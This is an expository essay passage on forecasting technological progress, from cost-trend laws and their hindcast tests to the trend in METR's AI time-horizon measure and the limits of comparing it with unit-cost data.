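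The solar case shows a weakness of extrapolating the cost of a whole system. When one component gets cheaper much faster than the rest, it eventually becomes a small share of the total cost, which then depends mostly on the slower components. A single trend line fitted to the total cannot predict this change.

### Technologies that never entered the data

The forecasts also depend on Nagy and colleagues' assumption that the same kind of process generates the costs of all technologies, with only its constants differing between them. A forecaster with a short record for a new product can therefore estimate likely errors from the other products in the collection. The data are consistent with this assumption, as all but one of the 62 technologies were inside the region where the model expects 95% of them to be.

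Hindcasts can only test technologies in the database, and failed ones rarely get in. Suppose 100 new products all get cheaper for four years, then 60 keep improving and 40 stall and disappear by year six. A forecaster who extends the early trend will be wrong about 40 of them. The study required at least ten unbroken years of data, so it would exclude those 40, and hindcasts from year four would test only the other 60. Holding back later data does not remove this bias, because products had to survive to be included.

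Pooling many technologies does not remove survivorship bias, because the bias runs in the same direction in every series. Adding more survivors makes the estimates more precise but not more representative. The study's error estimates therefore apply best to established products and are probably too small for a new invention that may fail.

The missing failures affect the ranking of the laws less, because every law was tested on the same products. But they probably include many products whose production stalled or collapsed, and the laws' predictions differ most for such products. Moore's law and Wright's law may therefore have nearly tied partly because the dataset overrepresents products with steadily growing production.

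## Later tests, probability forecasts and arguments about AI

Other researchers carried out the later tests, mainly Farmer, by then at Oxford, and his colleague François Lafond. They took most of their data from the database Nagy had helped to build, but he was not a co-author. They wanted distributional forecasts, which give probabilities for a range of future costs instead of a single estimate.

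### Moore's law as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond modeled cost as a random walk with drift, whereas the 2013 study had treated it as a trend line with temporary deviations. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so one bad year raises all later costs. A forecast starts from the latest observed cost and extends the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last costs in the record because the costs in between cancel out.

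Such a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. One is that new shocks keep arriving. If each has variance *K*² and they are independent, they contribute *hK*² after *h* years. The other is that the drift is only an estimate. An average of *n* yearly changes has variance *K*²/*n*, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year. After *h* years the mistake is *h* times as large and its variance *h*² times as large. Together these give

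variance of the logarithmic error = *K*²·(*h* + *h*²/*n*)

With ten yearly changes of data, the part from the drift and the part from new shocks are equal ten years ahead. Twenty years ahead, the part from the drift is twice as large as the other.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. Using only six years of data for each forecast let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighboring years were positively correlated, so they added a constant *θ* for this correlation and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon. Averaging the estimates from individual cost records gave only about 0.25. By using 0.63, they fitted the width of their ranges partly to the errors they were trying to explain, although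 one constant had to fit all twenty horizons.

Their solar forecast shows how the formula works. A solar module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 yearly changes, the drift was −0.10 and *K* was 0.15. For 2030, *h* is 17, so the central forecast is 0.82·e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The expression in brackets is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15·√25.8, or 0.76. The correlation between shocks raises this to about 1.03. The 95% range is $0.02 to $1.13, and there is a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same method implies $0.45 for 2019, slightly above the $0.38 that Our World in Data gives for that year.

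A range this wide can still help an investor, because it gives the odds that one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond considered a competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and does not improve on average. They estimated that solar would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years.

The test has two weaknesses. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant. A forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known to exclude it. Dropping them makes the sample more favorable, adding to the survivorship problem it shares with the 2013 study.

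### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* applied the same approach to Wright's law, using data on 51 technologies. In this version, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is proportional to the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a shock. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the error formula is the same as for Moore's law.

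Moore's law and Wright's law again performed almost equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows how strongly cumulative production smooths out jumps in annual production. When production grows at a rate of 0.20 a year, the variance of growth in cumulative production is about a tenth of the variance of growth in annual production. Cumulative production therefore grows at a fairly steady rate, so using it to predict costs is much like using time. For solar modules, Moore's law gave an expected yearly change in log cost of −0.1213 and Wright's law gave −0.1209.

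In the formula for Wright's law, the part of the forecast variance that comes from estimating the learning rate grows with the square of future production growth. If a government doubles the growth rate, that part becomes four times as large. Wright's law forecasts are therefore least certain for a sudden expansion, which is also where they differ most from Moore's law forecasts.

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) examined whether production causes costs to fall, a question that better forecasts would not settle. They used data on American military production during the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it was fighting a war, not because they had become cheaper. According to INET Oxford, the Institute for New Economic Thinking where Lafond and Farmer work, production also rose and then declined. This allowed the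 team to estimate separate contributions from annual production, cumulative production and time, which usually rise together. Earlier studies of the war had mostly used small data sets on particular products, while this one used an unusually large collection, including several original data sets.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer credited about half of the decline in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that depended only on time. If a weapon's cost halved, experience alone would have cut it by about 29%.

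This puts the effect of extra production between the two laws. In the earlier example of a $100 product whose production growth doubles after ten years, Moore's law predicted a cost of $13.50 in year 20 and Wright's law $5.00. If experience accounts for half of the decline, the cost would be about $8.20.

The wartime result is the best evidence in this line of work that buying more of a product can make it cheaper, but the even split may not carry over to solar panels or computer chips. The time trend also includes any other improvements made during the war, possibly from publicly funded research or from factories copying each other's methods. A government could influence some of those too.

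### Where the method stands

Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford and sets out a research agenda. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts from models with those from experts, and Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied forecasts based on past data to the energy transition. Farmer and Lafond had already argued for using models and experts side by side. They pointed out that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and that the accuracy of expert forecasts is very hard to assess.

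Wright's law requires a forecast of production. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, offer a way to make one for technologies whose adoption follows an S-curve. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy consumed today, but the 90% range is wide, from 18 to 290. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves.

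Farmer leads a program at INET Oxford that works on energy and will also collect data on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve.

### How long does a steady trend last?

Nagy's own findings appear only occasionally in arguments about AI. One example is the LessWrong entry on technological forecasting, which includes a warning about S-shaped curves. Another is a forum comment from a debate about the singularity, *My model is that most industries start with fast s-curve like growth*. The commenter looked at the charts in the 2013 paper and those of Farmer and Lafond and thought many of the curves were S-shaped, but did not run any regressions.

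The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that this is little help in predicting when. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he collects forecasts that trends would bend sooner than they did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official forecasters wrongly predicted the same for growth in solar deployment. In early 2026, a team from Wharton predicted that a well-known measure of AI capability would flatten, but the next model released did not follow their curve.

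Three chosen examples cannot show how often trends continue. The hindcasts give better evidence, because Farmer and Lafond forecast from every possible date and counted the errors whether or not the trend had broken. They found several clear breaks in their data, but not enough large ones to make forecasting useless. Alexander does not cite this work, but it supports his argument, at least for the kinds of product it covers.

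He prefers to forecast a trend by understanding the process behind it, as an engineer who knows the limits of an engine can estimate its top speed. If the process is completely unknown, he suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019 and expects it to last about seven more years. In the version of the law he uses, a trend that is *t* years old has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more years. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

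The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, which may have been in 2024. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that progress on that same measure of AI capability sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. If the clock starts in 2024, the trend was only about two years old, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 50%. Lindy's law also doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

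### Time horizons and their doubling time

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to the models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself doesn't necessarily work for an hour.

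*Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that nobody can forecast the scores of future models on tests that do not exist yet, and that current tests soon become too easy. Measuring tasks by human working time solves this problem by putting results from different tests on a common scale, so a single chart can include both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and models that write complex programs.

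Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *METR time horizons* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time in November 2026 did not yet show a slowdown.

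Small differences in the assumed pace soon produce large differences in the forecast. If the horizon kept doubling about every seven months, METR's earlier estimate, it would grow from 27 hours to about 290 hours in two more years, or seven weeks of full-time work. At the faster pace, it would reach about 2,700 hours, well over a year of work.

The random-walk formula helps explain the difficulty, though neither METR nor Farmer and Lafond apply it to time horizons. The METR record covers about seven years. If progress behaved like the costs in the database, then in a forecast seven years ahead, uncertainty about the drift would contribute as much to the error as new shocks. Testing more models from the same seven years would improve the estimate of the shocks but hardly improve the estimate of the drift, which depends on the two ends of the record. A forecaster who uses only data since 2024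 has a much shorter record and should be less certain.

Farmer and Lafond found that cost forecasts improved as they used more past data, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Applying this finding to AI would favor the slower long-run average over the recent pace. But doing so assumes that the drift is constant, and there are specific reasons to think AI's drift has changed.

One is that AI now helps to build AI. METR examined this at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. This kind of feedback could produce shrinking doubling times like those in Nagy's 2011 paper, and a random walk with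 constant drift would then predict too little progress. However, outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### Time horizons are not unit costs

Anyone who uses Nagy's results to support an AI forecast also assumes that the two kinds of data are alike. Neither Nagy nor METR makes the comparison that follows.

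Each of Nagy's records keeps the same functional unit throughout, so a fall from $2 to $1 is the same proportional saving as a fall from $20 to $10. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. A higher score usually means a better model, but it does not show how much better. Even when capability is measured in hours of human work, going from one hour to two may be a much larger or smaller improvement in ability than going from 100 to 200, though both double the time.

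The tasks used for the measure also change. METR's early 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. METR has little choice but to change the tasks, because models eventually solve nearly everything in a fixed set. But these changes can affect the trend, a problem that doesn't arise with the price of aluminum.

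METR normally treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when it rests on only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is off by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same, but an error that increases with task length would change the growth rate. Such an error could arise if METR recruited more capable people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

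A reliable doubling time on these tasks may still be a poor guide to other work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are much cleaner than real economically valuable work, and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. The newer tests that rely on judgment show a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the new evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Completing a test task does not guarantee that a model can do the corresponding job, whereas a ton of ammonia is useful to its buyer however the factory made it.

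Farmer and Lafond could check their probability ranges because they had dozens of cost records, some decades long. AI forecasters have one prominent time-horizon series, and it covers the leading models, much as the 2011 study covered only record-breaking machines. There is no comparable set of past capability trends for testing whether a 90% range contains the outcome 90% of the time.

The price of computing hardware is much more like Nagy's data, but it is a poor proxy for capability. Time horizons grew quickly despite the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found in graphics processors, because developers also spent more on computation and found better ways to train models. A forecaster could extend the hardware trend correctly and still badly underestimate what the models would be able to do.
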